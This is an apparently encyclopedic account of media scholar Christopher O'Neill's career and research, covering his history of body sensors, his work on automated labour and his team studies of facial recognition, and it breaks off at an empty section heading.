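# Christopher O'Neill: career and research on sensors, facial recognition and automated work

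## Education, appointments and collaborators

Christopher O'Neill is an Australian media scholar who studies how people use technology to measure, identify and supervise the human body. He is a Lecturer in Media in the School of Media, Film and Journalism at Monash University in Melbourne, and an affiliate of the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), a research centre spread over several Australian universities. His research covers the history of body sensors such as heart-rate monitors, facial recognition, and automated work and the people who oversee it. Stanford University Press publishes his book on the history of body sensors and a book he co-wrote on facial recognition.

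ADM+S's current profile of him, *Christopher O'Neill*, lists both of his posts. Some older pages are out of date. Monash Lens' *Christopher O'Neill*, for instance, still lists him as a postdoctoral research fellow, a job he had left by early 2025.

O'Neill draws on science and technology studies (STS) and critical media theory. STS is the study of how science and technology shape society and are shaped by it. An STS scholar might ask whose bodies the makers of a heart-rate monitor took as normal, and how its readings changed the habits of doctors and wearers. Critical media theory is the study of media as techniques that organise knowledge and power, beyond the messages they carry. A burglar alarm can count as a medium in this sense because it sorts the people at a door into residents and intruders, even though it carries no text or programme.

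### The Melbourne doctorate

*Somaletheia* (2019), O'Neill's doctoral thesis at the University of Melbourne, traces the history of sensors that produce data about the body, from the mid-nineteenth century to the Apple Watch. He wrote it in the School of Culture and Communication, supervised by Robert Hassan and Bjorn Nansen, on a Research Training Program Scholarship, an Australian award for research students. The December 2019 date on the title page is the date of submission, and Monash Lens lists the degree as completed in 2020.

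Two chapters of O'Neill's thesis adapt articles he published in 2017, well before he submitted it. One, in *New Media & Society*, is about devices that measure the pulse, and the other, in the STS journal *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, is about the measurement of work. He wrote the thesis alone, but two later collaborators appear in it. He thanks Thao Phan, who later worked alongside him at Monash, among the friends he ate lunch with. He takes the idea of a "sensor society", in which everyday devices also collect data, from Mark Andrejevic and Mark Burdon. Andrejevic was later the senior colleague in his first postdoctoral position.

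### ADM+S and the Monash fellowship

That post was at ADM+S, a centre that studies automated decision-making, the use of software to make or guide decisions in matters such as welfare, lending and medical diagnosis. The Australian Research Council (ARC), a federal funding agency, approved money for the centre in November 2019. According to the ARC's *ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society* (2019), the grant is worth A$31.78 million and runs from 27 August 2020 to 26 August 2027, about eight months later than the council first planned.

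The centre brings scholars from the humanities, the social sciences and law together with computer scientists. It has four research programs (People, Data, Machines and Institutions), and UNSW Sydney's *Automated Decision Making and Society* lists four areas in which it applies them: health, social services, mobilities, and news and media. In its annual report for 2025, ADM+S counted eight universities, 20 partner organisations and 230 members. O'Neill is one of 121 affiliates, whom the centre counts separately from its members. The centre also reported 211 publications for the year, 50 briefings to government, industry and community groups, and ten submissions to major inquiries. Its partners include the Australian Red Cross and the public broadcaster ABC, as well as Google Australia and the telephone company Telstra, which build and run the kind of automated systems the centre studies.

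Each university in the centre has a branch, called a node. Andrejevic, a professor of media at Monash who writes on digital surveillance, convenes the Monash node. He has also led an ARC project on Australian attitudes to facial recognition, according to *Professor Mark Andrejevic*, a biography from the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA). O'Neill worked with him at Monash for three years as a postdoctoral research fellow. The facial recognition research produced O'Neill's second book, which he wrote with Andrejevic, Neil Selwyn (also of Monash) and other Australian researchers.

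The exact dates of the fellowship are uncertain. O'Neill held it by May 2022, when the centre announced that he would travel to California, and still held it in May 2023, when he was the discussant at a seminar on how Australia governs facial recognition. Deakin Science and Society Network's *Infrastructures of Facial Recognition Technologies in Australia* (2023) describes him as an ADM+S fellow at Monash. By March 2025 he was at Deakin, and Campbell (2025), in *ADM+S Affiliate Dr Christopher O’Neill awarded prestigious Fulbright Scholarship*, wrote that he had "recently completed" the Monash post. If the fellowship lasted three years, he most likely started in 2021 or early 2022 and finished in 2024 or very early 2025.

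At Monash, O'Neill also turned to research on labour. Campbell describes part of his work there as a critical analysis of the role of the human in automated work and surveillance. O'Neill and Lauren Kelly, a doctoral researcher at RMIT University and fellow ADM+S member, organised an international workshop on logistical labour, the work of storing and moving goods. The workshop led to a special issue of the journal *Work Organisation, Labour & Globalisation*, which was still forthcoming in March 2025. O'Neill told Campbell that the chance to develop his work on labour and automation at ADM+S had led to his later Fulbright award.

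### Berkeley, 2022

Midway through the fellowship, O'Neill spent six weeks as a visiting fellow at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing at the University of California, Berkeley, for a summer programme called AI and Humanity. Storey (2022), in *AI and Humanity Research Cluster at UC Berkeley*, described a plan for some 20 to 25 researchers from law, the humanities, the social sciences and computer science to work together for six weeks and hold a three-day workshop. The programme's three themes were the human in the loop (a person who supervises, corrects or approves what an automated process does), how people and AI systems can complement each other, and how machines make people "readable".

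Three others from ADM+S went to the workshop with him. Jake Goldenfein of Melbourne Law School was one of the organisers. Thao Phan, by then also a research fellow at Monash, studies race and technology within feminist STS. Kacper Sokol, then at RMIT, works on methods for explaining the output of automated systems. Another organiser, Tom Gilbert, was a former member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley group that works on AI safety. According to CHAI's *Simons Institute, AI and Humanity Workshop at UC Berkeley* (2022), the workshop ran from 13 to 15 July.

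O'Neill gave a talk on the history of the human in the loop, with particular attention to a French tradition of research on work. He also led a seminar on error as a disruptive force in automated systems, and he remained interested in both subjects.

The visitors from Australia then wrote about the summer for the centre's website. In *Who is the 'human' in human-centred AI?*, Phan, O'Neill and Sokol (2022) began with an old observation by Lisanne Bainbridge, a human factors researcher, that organisations automate a task because people are fallible and then ask those same people to watch over the machine. They argued that the higher the stakes of an AI system, the more its defenders rely on the idea of an irreplaceable human who will catch its failures. In their view, the language of "AI safety" hides this contradiction behind phrases such as "human-centred AI", "human-compatible AI" and "human-in-the-loop".

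The essay criticises vocabulary and does not examine any particular safety method, so it cannot show whether the methods have the same fault as the words. The visitors also seem to have disagreed about the words. In May, Sokol had told Storey that he looked forward to the programme as a way to advance "human-compatible AI research". Phan and colleagues were frank about such differences, and described translating between disciplines as perhaps one of the hardest parts of the summer, and one of the most productive.

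Campbell later wrote that the visit lasted two months and mistakenly placed it at the "University of Southern California in Berkley". The University of Southern California is a separate, private university in Los Angeles. Campbell probably confused it with Berkeley because it was to host O'Neill's Fulbright visit, the subject of the article. O'Neill told Campbell that he had since organised workshops and conference streams with researchers he met at Berkeley.

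### Deakin and the AusSTS network

By early 2025 O'Neill had moved to Deakin University as a postdoctoral research fellow at its Alfred Deakin Institute for Citizenship and Globalisation. The institute described his subject as the role of automation in "contemporary biopower". Biopower is related to biopolitics, a term scholars mostly take from the French philosopher Michel Foucault for the government of a population through its members' bodies, health and movement. O'Neill gave an example in a talk at Edinburgh on 12 March 2025. According to the Edinburgh Futures Institute's summary, *The face of the child, the face of the corpse*, military and industrial researchers model how a child's face grows and how a corpse's face decays, so that both growth and death become material for state identification systems.

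O'Neill is a member of the executive of the Australasian Science and Technology Studies Network (AusSTS), which STS Infrastructures' *STS at Deakin University* describes as a network for postgraduates and early career researchers. The Deakin Science and Society Network hosts AusSTS. The anthropologist Emma Kowal formed the Deakin network in 2016, and it is part of the Alfred Deakin Institute.

AusSTS says it was founded because very few university departments in Australia and New Zealand teach STS under that name, despite the region's long record of critical research on science and technology. Its members come from anthropology, sociology, Indigenous studies, media studies, the history and philosophy of science and other fields. Phan made much the same point in a conference conversation reported by 4S, the international Society for Social Studies of Science, when she remarked that STS in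 the region is less like a defined field and more like a network. O'Neill, for example, took his doctorate in a school of culture and communication and now teaches in a school of media.

In 2025 he convened the network's annual conference, "Signals and Noises", in Melbourne from 9 to 11 July. The first day was at the National Communication Museum in Hawthorn, alongside the museum's exhibition "Signal to Noise", and included a panel on the infrastructures of noise, workshops and an evening public event. The National Communication Museum's *AusSTS 2025* (2025) names the exhibition's curators as Eryk Salvaggio, Emily Siddons and Joel Stern, who is also an ADM+S researcher. The other two days were at Deakin's city campus, with papers, longer discussions of work in progress, and "making and doing" sessions, in which presenters showed posters and installations.

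O'Neill also spoke at ADM+S's *Signals and Noises*, in the third day's keynote session on noise within health, with Warwick Anderson of the University of Sydney and Kari Lancaster of the University of Bath. Elizabeth Stephens, a cultural studies scholar at the University of Queensland, gave the previous day's keynote, on technologies of reproduction. She and O'Neill are now partners on a research grant.

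The conference's funding came from sponsors with which O'Neill already had ties. Deakin Science and Society Network (2025) named itself, ADM+S, the museum and the journal *Science, Technology, & Human Values* as sponsors. The journal had published one of his first articles eight years earlier. The conference moved to Wellington for 2026.

### The Fulbright award and the return to Monash

O'Neill had by then won a Fulbright award, a grant from a United States government exchange programme. The Governor-General of Australia, Sam Mostyn, presented it to him at Parliament House in Canberra on 27 February 2025. Fulbright Australia's *Dr. Chris O'Neill* lists it as the Fulbright Victoria Scholarship, in the discipline "Science and Technology Studies/Media Theory", and ADM+S calls it a 2025–2026 postdoctoral scholarship.

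O'Neill planned to spend four months at the University of Southern California, from August 2025, with Mike Ananny, an associate professor of communication and journalism at its Annenberg School. Ananny's research group studies media as sociotechnical systems, or arrangements of people and machines. O'Neill proposed to study what happens when automated systems at work go wrong. He reasoned that an error can expose assumptions that stay hidden while a system runs smoothly, including assumptions about what its human workers will do to keep it going. In his statement for Fulbright Australia, he wrote that there was already "practically no domain of working life untouched by automation" in Australia or the United States, and that a just transition would have to start from a better understanding of the people still inside these systems. His current ADM+S profile refers to the visit in the past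 tense.

O'Neill probably returned to Monash at the very end of 2025 or in 2026. The ADM+S annual report for 2025 still lists him at Deakin, and the profile that describes him as a Monash lecturer dates from after his Fulbright visit. He held his first fellowship at Monash, and now teaches there in the school where Andrejevic is a professor.

O'Neill's newest collaboration, with Stephens, also began in 2026. He is a chief investigator on their ARC project about the history of workplace fatigue and the automated systems that employers now use to manage it. The University of Queensland's *A Cultural History of Workplace Fatigue* lists the project as running from 2026 to 2029.

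## The history of body sensors: doctoral thesis and first book

O'Neill's interest in fatigue goes back to his doctoral thesis, *Somaletheia*, which has a chapter on physiologists who recorded the breathing of metalworkers in the 1910s. In it he tries to explain why people go on measuring the body with instruments that repeatedly misread it. He argues that the errors are part of how the instruments work. A misreading gives a doctor, manager or householder a reason to adjust the device, watch more closely, or change how somebody else behaves.

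### Two births of the sensor society

In 2015, Andrejevic and Burdon described the "sensor society", arguing that phones and other interactive devices collect data all the time, without the user doing anything. People who think they are using a device are also producing data for the company behind it. Andrejevic and Burdon argue that this makes people more passive and easier to govern, and want the public to understand it better.

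O'Neill accepts much of this, but disagrees about when it started. He argues that the sensor society was born twice, first in the 1850s, when inventors built the first electrical burglar alarms and wearable pulse recorders, and again in the early 21st century, as small networked sensors spread into watches, offices and homes. He thinks scholars missed the earlier history because they were influenced by the Quantified Self, a movement of people who track their own bodies with sensors and apps. Two *Wired* journalists founded the movement in 2007, and its members presented self-tracking as new.

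"Birth" may be too strong a word for either date. Several of O'Neill's own examples date from between 1910 and 1940, which suggests a more continuous history than two separate beginnings.

The argument depends on a broad meaning of "biosensor". Engineers usually reserve the word for devices that combine a biological element, such as sweat or saliva, with a chemical detector. O'Neill follows the anthropologist Dawn Nafus in using it for any sensor that produces data about the body, including heart-rate monitors and home motion sensors. Roberts, Mackenzie and Mort (2022), in *Introduction*, quote an even broader description by Nafus, of biosensors as devices that "indicate something about the body or the physical environment".

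His method, the study of cultural techniques, comes from German media theory, above all from Bernhard Siegert. Cultural techniques are practical operations, such as measuring or recording, that produce distinctions people later take as natural. People counted before they had a concept of number, for example, and sang before they had a system of notes. O'Neill argues that health, productivity and home likewise had no essence before people developed techniques for measuring and managing them. He therefore reads doctors' handbooks, patents, advertisements and product manuals to find out what people did with the sensors.

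O'Neill coined the word "somaletheia" from the Greek *soma*, body, and *aletheia*, which means truth or, literally, unveiling. It can be read to mean that an instrument unveils the body or, if split into *soma* and *letheia*, that the body is the veil. O'Neill uses it for the way measurement treats the body as both the source of truth and the thing that hides it. For example, a doctor has to record a pulse from the wrist, but the tendons there can spoil the recording. He borrows *aletheia* from the philosopher Martin Heidegger, but he does not argue that sensors give a false picture of the body or that a more poetic understanding should replace it.

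### The clinic: Marey's pulse recorder and the Apple Watch

The French physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey wanted to record the body's activity directly, without relying on a doctor's judgement. His sphygmograph of 1859 was light enough to wear on the wrist. A pad rested on the artery, a spring let it follow each beat, and a stylus traced the movement on a strip of paper driven by clockwork.

A German rival, Karl Vierordt, had built a heavier machine in 1855. It drew a single smooth wave for each beat, while Marey's drew a wave with a second, smaller rise. To prove that the second rise was real, Marey cited two other experiments. Johann Czermak had placed a small mirror over the artery and photographed the light it reflected, so that no heavy lever could distort the trace. Leonard Landois had tied down a dog, cut an artery in its leg and let the blood spurt onto a moving sheet of paper.

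O'Neill finds it strange that Marey relied on the dog. Marey had promoted his own method partly because older ones involved cutting into animals, whose pain and fear changed the pulse. A physiologist could reply that Marey was being careful, because the two experiments had different flaws, so their agreement with his trace was good evidence that it was accurate.

O'Neill is more convincing on what happened once doctors tried to use the device. In English handbooks of the period, he found doctors using touch to make it work, whereas historians such as Marta Braun have written that it helped to replace the doctor's touch with an objective record. The doctors' touch gained authority because the machine was unreliable. John Burdon-Sanderson added an adjustable spring in the 1860s and told his readers to try pressures between 100 and 300 grams until they got a legible trace. Robert Dudgeon warned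 in 1882 that athletic young men had stiff tendons that got in the way, and suggested bending the wrist a little. W. H. Broadbent wrote in 1890 that doctors should study the traces to train an "educated finger", which could then feel the force and firmness that the machine did not record.

O'Neill (2017), in *Haptic media and the cultural techniques of touch*, had already discussed this history alongside the Apple Watch. The watch shines green and infrared light into the wrist and calculates the pulse from changes in the light as blood moves through the skin. Movement, cold and a badly fitted strap can spoil the reading. The physiologist Alrick Hertzman had already listed movement and poor contact with the skin as sources of error in 1938. In 2015 Apple advised a "snug but comfortable" fit, and said that even under ideal conditions the watch might not work every time for everybody.

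Broadbent's doctor could compensate for a bad trace by feeling the pulse with a trained finger. Someone wearing a watch can only tighten the strap and try again, and in O'Neill's view must eventually see a doctor for an authoritative reading. If so, a product that promises people control over their own health would tie them more closely to the medical profession.

The evidence for that last step is thin, consisting mainly of Apple's advice, complaints on user forums and a lawsuit over the heart-rate readings of a Fitbit, a rival device. These show that people noticed the errors, but not that they saw a doctor about them. Anyone who doubts a heart rate can also check it with two fingers and a clock, which takes much less skill than judging the shape of a pulse.

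### The workplace: Amar's filers and the sociometer

In *Taylorism, the European Science of Work, and the Quantified Self at Work* (2017), O'Neill proposed that workplace sensors developed from the "European Science of Work", the historian Anson Rabinbach's name for a group of physiologists who studied fatigue so that employers could fit the work to the body. Other writers often call the sensors a new Taylorism, after Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who used a stopwatch to find the "one best way" to do each task. Jean-Maurice Lahy, one of the physiologists, complained that Taylor had timed men who were straining for a bonus, at a pace they could not keep up.

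Jules Amar's study of metal filers, published in 1917, is the most detailed example in the thesis. Amar fitted a filer with a spirometer, a breathing apparatus that supplied oxygen and recorded the force of each breath out. He used these recordings to measure fatigue. Over eight months he varied the filers' stance, the rhythm of their strokes and the length of their rests, and compared the work they did with how tired they became.

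This gave Amar a norm for filing. The filer should stand upright but relaxed, 20 centimetres from the vice, with his heels 25 centimetres apart and his feet at an angle of 68 degrees. He should make 70 movements a minute, let the file glide back without leaning on it, and rest completely for one minute after every five. Amar reported that a man who worked like this did at least twice as much as most workers, with a tired forearm but hardly any general fatigue.

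Amar then tested a 15-year-old apprentice with the same apparatus. A good filer's breathing made an even trace, but the boy's was jagged, and he was exhausted after two minutes. Amar treated the jaggedness as an error because it departed from the skilled man's trace. He looked for the cause in the boy's stance and found that the boy was pushing his chest over the vice and had set his feet badly, so he had to keep twisting his body to move the file. Amar blamed instructors who told beginners to stand stiff and straight.

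According to Amar, the boy "read for himself" the effect of his inexperience in the graph's uneven line and changed how he worked. O'Neill sees this as a new kind of instruction. The trace made the boy's awkwardness visible as a fault and gave Amar a reason to correct it. It also let the boy feel that he was learning about his own body, whereas a foreman would simply have given him an order.

The example also exposes a problem with O'Neill's idea of error. He defines "biological errancy" as the capacity of bodies to fall outside a given range or fail to line up with it, and he uses the term for two different kinds of error. As far as one can tell from Amar's account, the spirometer worked correctly, and the boy's uneven breathing was an error only in the sense that it departed from a norm. A watch that misreads a pulse, by contrast, produces a wrong number. A better sensor would correct that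 number, but it would only make the boy's uneven breathing easier to see.

Amar's figures in centimetres and degrees also look rather like a "one best way". He differed from Taylor mainly in measuring fatigue as well as output, and that difference mattered to workers. Workers at Renault had gone on strike against Taylor's methods in 1912 and 1913, but the historian Laura Levine Frader found that French telephone workers proposed that managers use research by Lahy and others to end overwork. O'Neill stresses that employers adopted the softer methods to reduce militancy. Both accounts can be right, since a longer break benefits a worker and also removes a reason to strike.

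The modern counterpart in the thesis is the sociometer, a badge that office workers wear around the neck. Its developer, Alex Pentland, equipped it with a microphone, an accelerometer that tracks body movement, and an infrared sensor that detects when people face each other. He looks for "honest signals", habits that are hard to fake, such as how much people copy each other's gestures. His firm, Humanyze, studied an office in Tokyo and reported that workers were more productive the more balanced and engaged their conversations were. Some companies have moved office partitions in response to such data.

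Amar had a target posture and rhythm, but the sociometer has no final target, so managers can always change the seating plan and measure again. O'Neill therefore calls such systems "neo-post-Taylorist", a term he admits is ungainly. He limits the argument to office work and concedes that the wearable computers in Amazon's warehouses resemble Taylorism at its worst.

Phoebe Moore, a labour researcher who interviewed closely tracked office workers, disagrees with O'Neill about the badge. She expects it to lead managers back to prescribing correct movements, much as Taylor did. O'Neill relies heavily on what Pentland and the software companies published about their own products. These publications are good evidence of what they were trying to do, but not enough to establish what happened to the staff.

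### The home: Pope's alarm and Amazon Key

Augustus Pope, a Boston priest, patented an electromagnetic burglar alarm in 1852. Opening a protected door or window closed an electrical circuit and set off the alarm. A panel, usually in a bedroom, showed which part of the house someone had entered. Edwin Holmes bought the patent in 1857 and built a successful business on it.

Holmes's advertising warned of the "midnight assassin", but O'Neill argues that much of the later engineering served to monitor people already living in the house. Clocks could switch parts of the system on and off at set hours. In some later models, a servant who turned off a morning alarm clock also disarmed the kitchen and the other rooms needed for the first jobs of the day, while the rest of the house stayed armed. Mark Twain owned one of these systems in Connecticut and wrote about its problems. O'Neill finds in Twain's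 writing both suspicion of the alarm and delight in the authority it gave him over the household.

O'Neill's modern example is Amazon Key, which lets delivery workers into customers' homes. He groups it with Walmart's deliveries straight to the fridge and other uses of smart locks. Householders can limit which parts of the home a worker may enter, or at what times. He calls the result the "fleeting home", whose boundaries move around the visiting worker and need constant checking. Victorian employers mostly wanted servants to keep to a fixed order, while the new systems are built for a changing set of cleaners, dog walkers and couriers.

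We learn a good deal about class and domestic work from the comparison, but it fits the theory of somaletheia less well than the other two. Pope's sensor detected the position of a door, so it is a biosensor only in the broadest sense. A servant in the wrong room at the wrong hour has broken a rule without any instrument misreading the servant's body.

### Error, resistance and the critics of measurement

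Critics of measurement often put their hope in what it leaves out. The French philosopher Georges Canguilhem argued this strongly in a 1988 lecture. He held that a living body is healthy when it can go beyond its existing norms and create new ones. In his view, no apparatus can measure this capacity, because any apparatus must start from an existing norm. He concluded that public health experts who reduce health to figures miss what matters about it.

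E. P. Thompson contrasted the clock time of the factory with the older rhythms of farming and fishing, which followed the seasons and the tides. Henri Lefebvre made the related argument that industrial time never fully controls hunger, sleep and sex.

O'Neill replies that managers and engineers have already found uses for what measurement leaves out. Amar scheduled a minute of rest to account for the tiredness that had turned workers against Taylor. The sociometer has no fixed standard for workers to reject. O'Neill compares its shifting norms to Canguilhem's account of life. In this comparison, the ability to make new norms, which Canguilhem prized in the body, becomes a feature of office management. O'Neill takes no position on whether something in the body will always escape measurement, but he argues that such an escape does not amount to resistance, because somebody can use it as a reason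 to measure again.

In *Biomedia* (2004), Eugene Thacker wrote about DNA computing and other technologies in which biological material itself processes information. He argued that the biological and the digital now exist inside each other, and that such technology aims to improve the body, not to leave it behind. O'Neill agrees that researchers since Marey have wanted a measurement that coincides with the body, but he objects that in his cases it never does, and that people then have to work on the gap. However, Thacker's examples are very different from a pulse recorder or a badge, so the failure of those devices cannot refute his claims about DNA.

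O'Neill's examples also complicate Andrejevic and Burdon's worry about passive users. Burdon-Sanderson's readers and Amar's apprentice were actively adjusting the instrument or themselves, and people who do this can still come under closer control.

### How far three settings can carry the claim

O'Neill says he chose the clinic, the workplace and the home because they are important and show the process particularly clearly. Cases chosen this way can show that the process happens, and because the three places are so different, it is unlikely to be limited to medicine. To show how common it is, he would also need cases in which people fixed an error for good or gave up on the sensor.

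The thesis contains some cases in which error led people to stop measuring, at least with a particular device. Doctors eventually abandoned the sphygmograph, partly because it was fiddly to use. Stine Lomborg and colleagues found in 2018 that reminders and failed readings annoyed many self-trackers, and O'Neill notes a strong tendency among self-trackers to stop.

He could answer that the inflatable blood-pressure cuff soon replaced the sphygmograph, so measurement as a whole kept growing. But if failed and successful devices both count as support for his claim, it is hard to say what would count against it. It would be safer to claim only that someone with the authority to decide what a misreading means can use it to justify more measurement. Amar had that authority over the apprentice, but nobody has it over the owner of a fitness tracker, who can stop wearing it when bored.

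### From the thesis to the book

O'Neill's first book, *Cultural Techniques of Biosensing*, grew out of this research. The publisher lists it as a 184-page hardcover with a publication date of 22 September 2026. It is not certain that the book came out on time, because O'Neill's ADM+S profile still says that it "will be published" in 2026, though the centre may not have updated the page. ADM+S gives the subtitle as *A History of the Body in Error*.

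The book keeps the three settings and gives each two chapters. The thesis's separate chapters on German media theory and the Quantified Self do not appear in the book's contents list. The word "somaletheia" is missing from the title, the chapter titles and the publisher's description. The description puts the earlier argument in plain terms: sensor technologies "work by failing". The title of one chapter on the home quotes the boast "My Servants Cannot Possibly Leave a Door or Window Partly Open Without My Knowledge".

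The description also makes O'Neill's disagreement with other critics more explicit. Researchers often show only that a sensor is biased or inaccurate, and O'Neill wants them to also ask what effects those errors have.

The book does not seem to have any independent reviews yet. The publisher prints praise from Sun-ha Hong of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and David Parisi of New York University, but publishers choose endorsements to sell books. Parisi also has professional ties to O'Neill. He was a guest editor of the journal issue that carried O'Neill's 2017 article on touch, and a year later O'Neill (2018) reviewed Parisi's own book very warmly in *David Parisi's Archaeologies of Touch*. Such ties are normal in a small field, but they are a reason to wait for more independent reviewers.

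## Facial recognition: research with the Monash team

O'Neill wrote his thesis and first book alone, but nearly all his research on facial recognition is joint work. Most of it comes from "When Your Face is Your ID", a project that Andrejevic led at Monash. The Australian Research Council approved the project's grant (DP200100189) in December 2019. According to the council's *When Your Face is Your ID* (2021), the grant was worth A$305,090, and the researchers planned a national survey, focus groups, four case studies, seven journal articles and a book. They also planned to study China to anticipate where the technology might go.

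The chief investigators of Monash University's *When Your Face is Your ID* project are Andrejevic; Selwyn; Xin Gu, who studies creative industries at Monash; and Gavin Smith, a sociologist at the Australian National University (ANU) who has written about the people who watch CCTV screens. O'Neill is not a chief investigator, but he was publishing with them by April 2021. Most of the papers have five authors, so it is rarely possible to tell which ideas are his.

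### Matching one face or many

The team's fullest introduction to the technology is *Facial Recognition Technology*, by Selwyn, Andrejevic and colleagues, the first chapter of Matulionyte and Zalnieriute's *The Cambridge Handbook of Facial Recognition in the Modern State*. The chapter distinguishes two kinds of matching. In one-to-one matching, or verification, software compares a face with a single stored face to check that someone is who they claim to be, as when a phone scans its owner's face to unlock. The phone stays locked if a stranger picks it up, but the software cannot tell who the stranger is. In one-to-many matching, or identification, software compares a face with a database of thousands or even millions, so it can identify someone in a crowd.

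In both cases the software makes a template from a photograph of a known person and compares new photographs with it. Andrejevic (2024) points out in *Australians like facial recognition for ID* that the result is a probability, so somebody has to decide how strong a match must be. That decision is harder when the database is large. If a system wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons, a thief has a one-in-a-million chance of unlocking a stolen phone, but a search for one face among ten million others would return about ten wrong people.

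The team adds a third category, "facial processing", in which software tries to infer what someone is like or how they feel. Recruiters have used it to judge whether job applicants are stressed or lying, which the team says has no scientific basis. In the chapter, the team also says it is impossible to infer someone's age accurately from their face. That is an overstatement, because software can often estimate age to within a few years, though not closely enough to tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old.

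### The team's main concerns

Much of the chapter is about function creep, in which a system people accepted for one purpose is used for others they did not accept. A casino might install cameras to turn away problem gamblers who have asked to be kept out. The same cameras can spot big spenders at the door and, hypothetically, could one day pick out people who gamble too much so that staff can tempt them to continue. The chapter also describes real cases. Moscow introduced its camera network in the name of visitor safety at the 2018 football World Cup, extended it to enforce quarantine, and later used it to identify anti-war protesters. In parts of India, police took over a system for checking on people in home quarantine and used it to enforce house arrest.

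Errors are another concern. Airports have good light, good passport photographs and passengers who want the camera to recognise them, and they report success rates well above 99%. Even so, Selwyn and colleagues calculate that such a system may wrongly stop one passenger in a few hundred. Error rates are higher in worse conditions, and trials have found higher rates for women of colour in particular. Police have arrested innocent people after false matches, and Uber drivers have lost shifts because the software did not recognise them.

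The team argues that better training data would not be enough, because even an accurate system does harm in the hands of a racist police officer or a suspicious employer, and in an unequal society most of the harm falls on people who are already worse off. They borrow the term "luxury surveillance" from Chris Gilliard and David Golumbia, who observed that middle-class consumers pay for tracking devices much like those that authorities force on other people. A homeowner may buy a doorbell that recognises visitors, while the British government ordered smartwatches on which migrants charged with criminal offences have to scan their faces up to five times a day.

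The team treats two problems as one when it says that the harms cannot be "fixed". Engineers can narrow the gap in error rates between groups, which benefits anyone who escapes a false arrest as a result. But they cannot decide what the police may use a correct match for, and the team has a stronger case on this second problem.

The team has little faith in consent either, because a sign at a supermarket door offers no real choice to somebody who needs to buy food. Some critics want an outright ban, including Luke Stark, who called facial recognition "the plutonium of AI". Selwyn and colleagues doubt that a general ban is practical, although they note that more than two dozen US municipalities banned government use of one-to-many matching in the early 2020s. Among other measures, they propose banning the reuse of facial data without the person's authorisation. This fits somewhat awkwardly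 with their distrust of consent, but refusing a later use of one's data is easier than avoiding the only supermarket in town.

### Exams and children

Two of the team's earlier studies examine how the technology gains acceptance. The first, *A necessary evil?* (Selwyn, O'Neill and colleagues, 2021), covers the software that universities used to watch students during online exams. It was among the project's first empirical publications, according to Monash University's *new paper on Online Exam Proctoring*. The paper approaches the software through "domestication", the study of how people fit a new medium into their routines until it seems ordinary.

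The researchers interviewed students, activists, tutors, academics, managers and technical staff at several Australian universities. They summarised the results for a general audience in *Online exam monitoring is now common in Australian universities*, an article for The Conversation. At least 24 universities in Australia and New Zealand used some form of online proctoring in 2020. Many systems tracked students' faces, gaze and typing, and flagged behaviour such as looking around the room. A remote worker in India or the Philippines often then reviewed the recording, reportedly for about A$3.50 an hour.

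Students protested, and some subjects limited or dropped the software. But after the exams, some of the students the team interviewed had become resigned to it, and a few liked being able to stay at home. One said that "you sort of forget they're watching you after a little bit". Tutors were less comfortable, because they still had to set up even "fully" automated systems and read their reports of suspicious behaviour. A technical officer said that universities rarely give up a technology once they have bought it. The interviews give a good idea of how people got used to the software, but not of how many did or whether the angriest students had moved to subjects without it.

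O'Neill is the first author of the second study, on how the facial recognition industry talks about children. For *'Ethical biometrics' and the face of the child* (2021), O'Neill, Smith and colleagues interviewed leading people in the industry and attended seven trade events between July 2020 and July 2021, based in the United States, Britain, Australia and Singapore. Companies knew that critics called their products racially biased, and wanted the public to see facial recognition as a way to look after vulnerable people. They often used children to make the point. The most prominent examples were auditing food aid, detecting adults who bring a child to the US border to pose as a family, and catching under-age gamblers in Australia.

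Children are also a technical problem for the industry, because their faces change as they grow and soon stop matching old photographs. In a journal article the following year, O'Neill, Selwyn and Smith, with Andrejevic and Gu, argued that the industry describes the child as both innocent and recalcitrant, and profits from the tension between the two. They wrote that the child's innocence makes surveillance look caring, while the changing face gives companies a reason to keep improving software that they can then use on adults. The argument resembles O'Neill's account of body sensors, in which a misreading becomes a reason to measure again.

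Trade shows are a good place to learn how an industry wants to be seen, but they reveal much less about why a border agency buys a system, or whether work on children's faces has improved the software police use on adults.

O'Neill wrote about the faces of the dead in a solo article, *Disaster, facial recognition technology, and the problem of the corpse* (2024), and later combined the two subjects in his Edinburgh talk. The policy proposals are the team's, and his other individual statements are short and general. His Monash Lens profile, for example, mentions a particular interest in how facial recognition cameras might affect ideas of identity and governance.

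### "Granular biopolitics"

The article on corpses appeared in a special issue of *New Media & Society* on automated responses to COVID-19, which O'Neill edited with Andrejevic. Nickels (2024), in *New Media & Society special issue*, describes the issue's subject as connected "crises of circulation", in which automated systems managed the movement of people, goods and air. The whole team wrote "Granular biopolitics" for the issue, with Andrejevic as first author and O'Neill as second.

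Facial technology had two main uses in the pandemic, according to the handbook chapter. Some cameras inferred a high temperature, a possible sign of infection, from a person's face. Other systems used facial recognition to check on people in home quarantine. Both promised a way to control the virus without restricting everyone's movement.

The article's subtitle refers to "the securitization of circulation", a phrase that recalls Foucault's 1978 lectures. Foucault described a kind of government that lets people and goods move and tries to keep the dangers of movement tolerable. A government that has only statistics must make the same rule for large groups of people. Melbourne's 2020 lockdown, for instance, kept most residents within five kilometres of home whether or not they had the virus.

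"Granular" control can differ from one person to the next. In *Biometric Re-Bordering*, a conference paper on the same idea, Andrejevic and Volcic defined it as using automated systems to make customised, targeted interventions in the physical environment. A door with a camera could open for someone who had recovered and stay shut for someone who should be in quarantine, so the authorities would not need to close the building.

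In the abstract of his University of Colorado Boulder talk *Biometrics and Granular Biopolitics* (2023), Andrejevic argued that automated vision lets borders expand into enclosures and those enclosures multiply. Shopping centres, stations and offices could each check people at the door, as a country checks travellers at its border. He called the pictures these systems take "operational images", meaning roughly that a machine can act on them without anyone looking.

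Officials restricted the movement of particular people long before they had cameras to help. In 1907, New York's health authorities confined Mary Mallon, a cook who carried typhoid. Facial recognition adds speed and scale, but some of the pandemic systems added little of either. A temperature camera sorts people without identifying them, and a quarantine check-in checks for one expected person. Moscow's network of more than 175,000 cameras fits the theory much better, because it could pick one person out of a crowd and connect them to a rule about where they should be. The network also supports Andrejevic and Volcic's prediction that such surveillance would probably outlast the pandemic.

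### When the technology works

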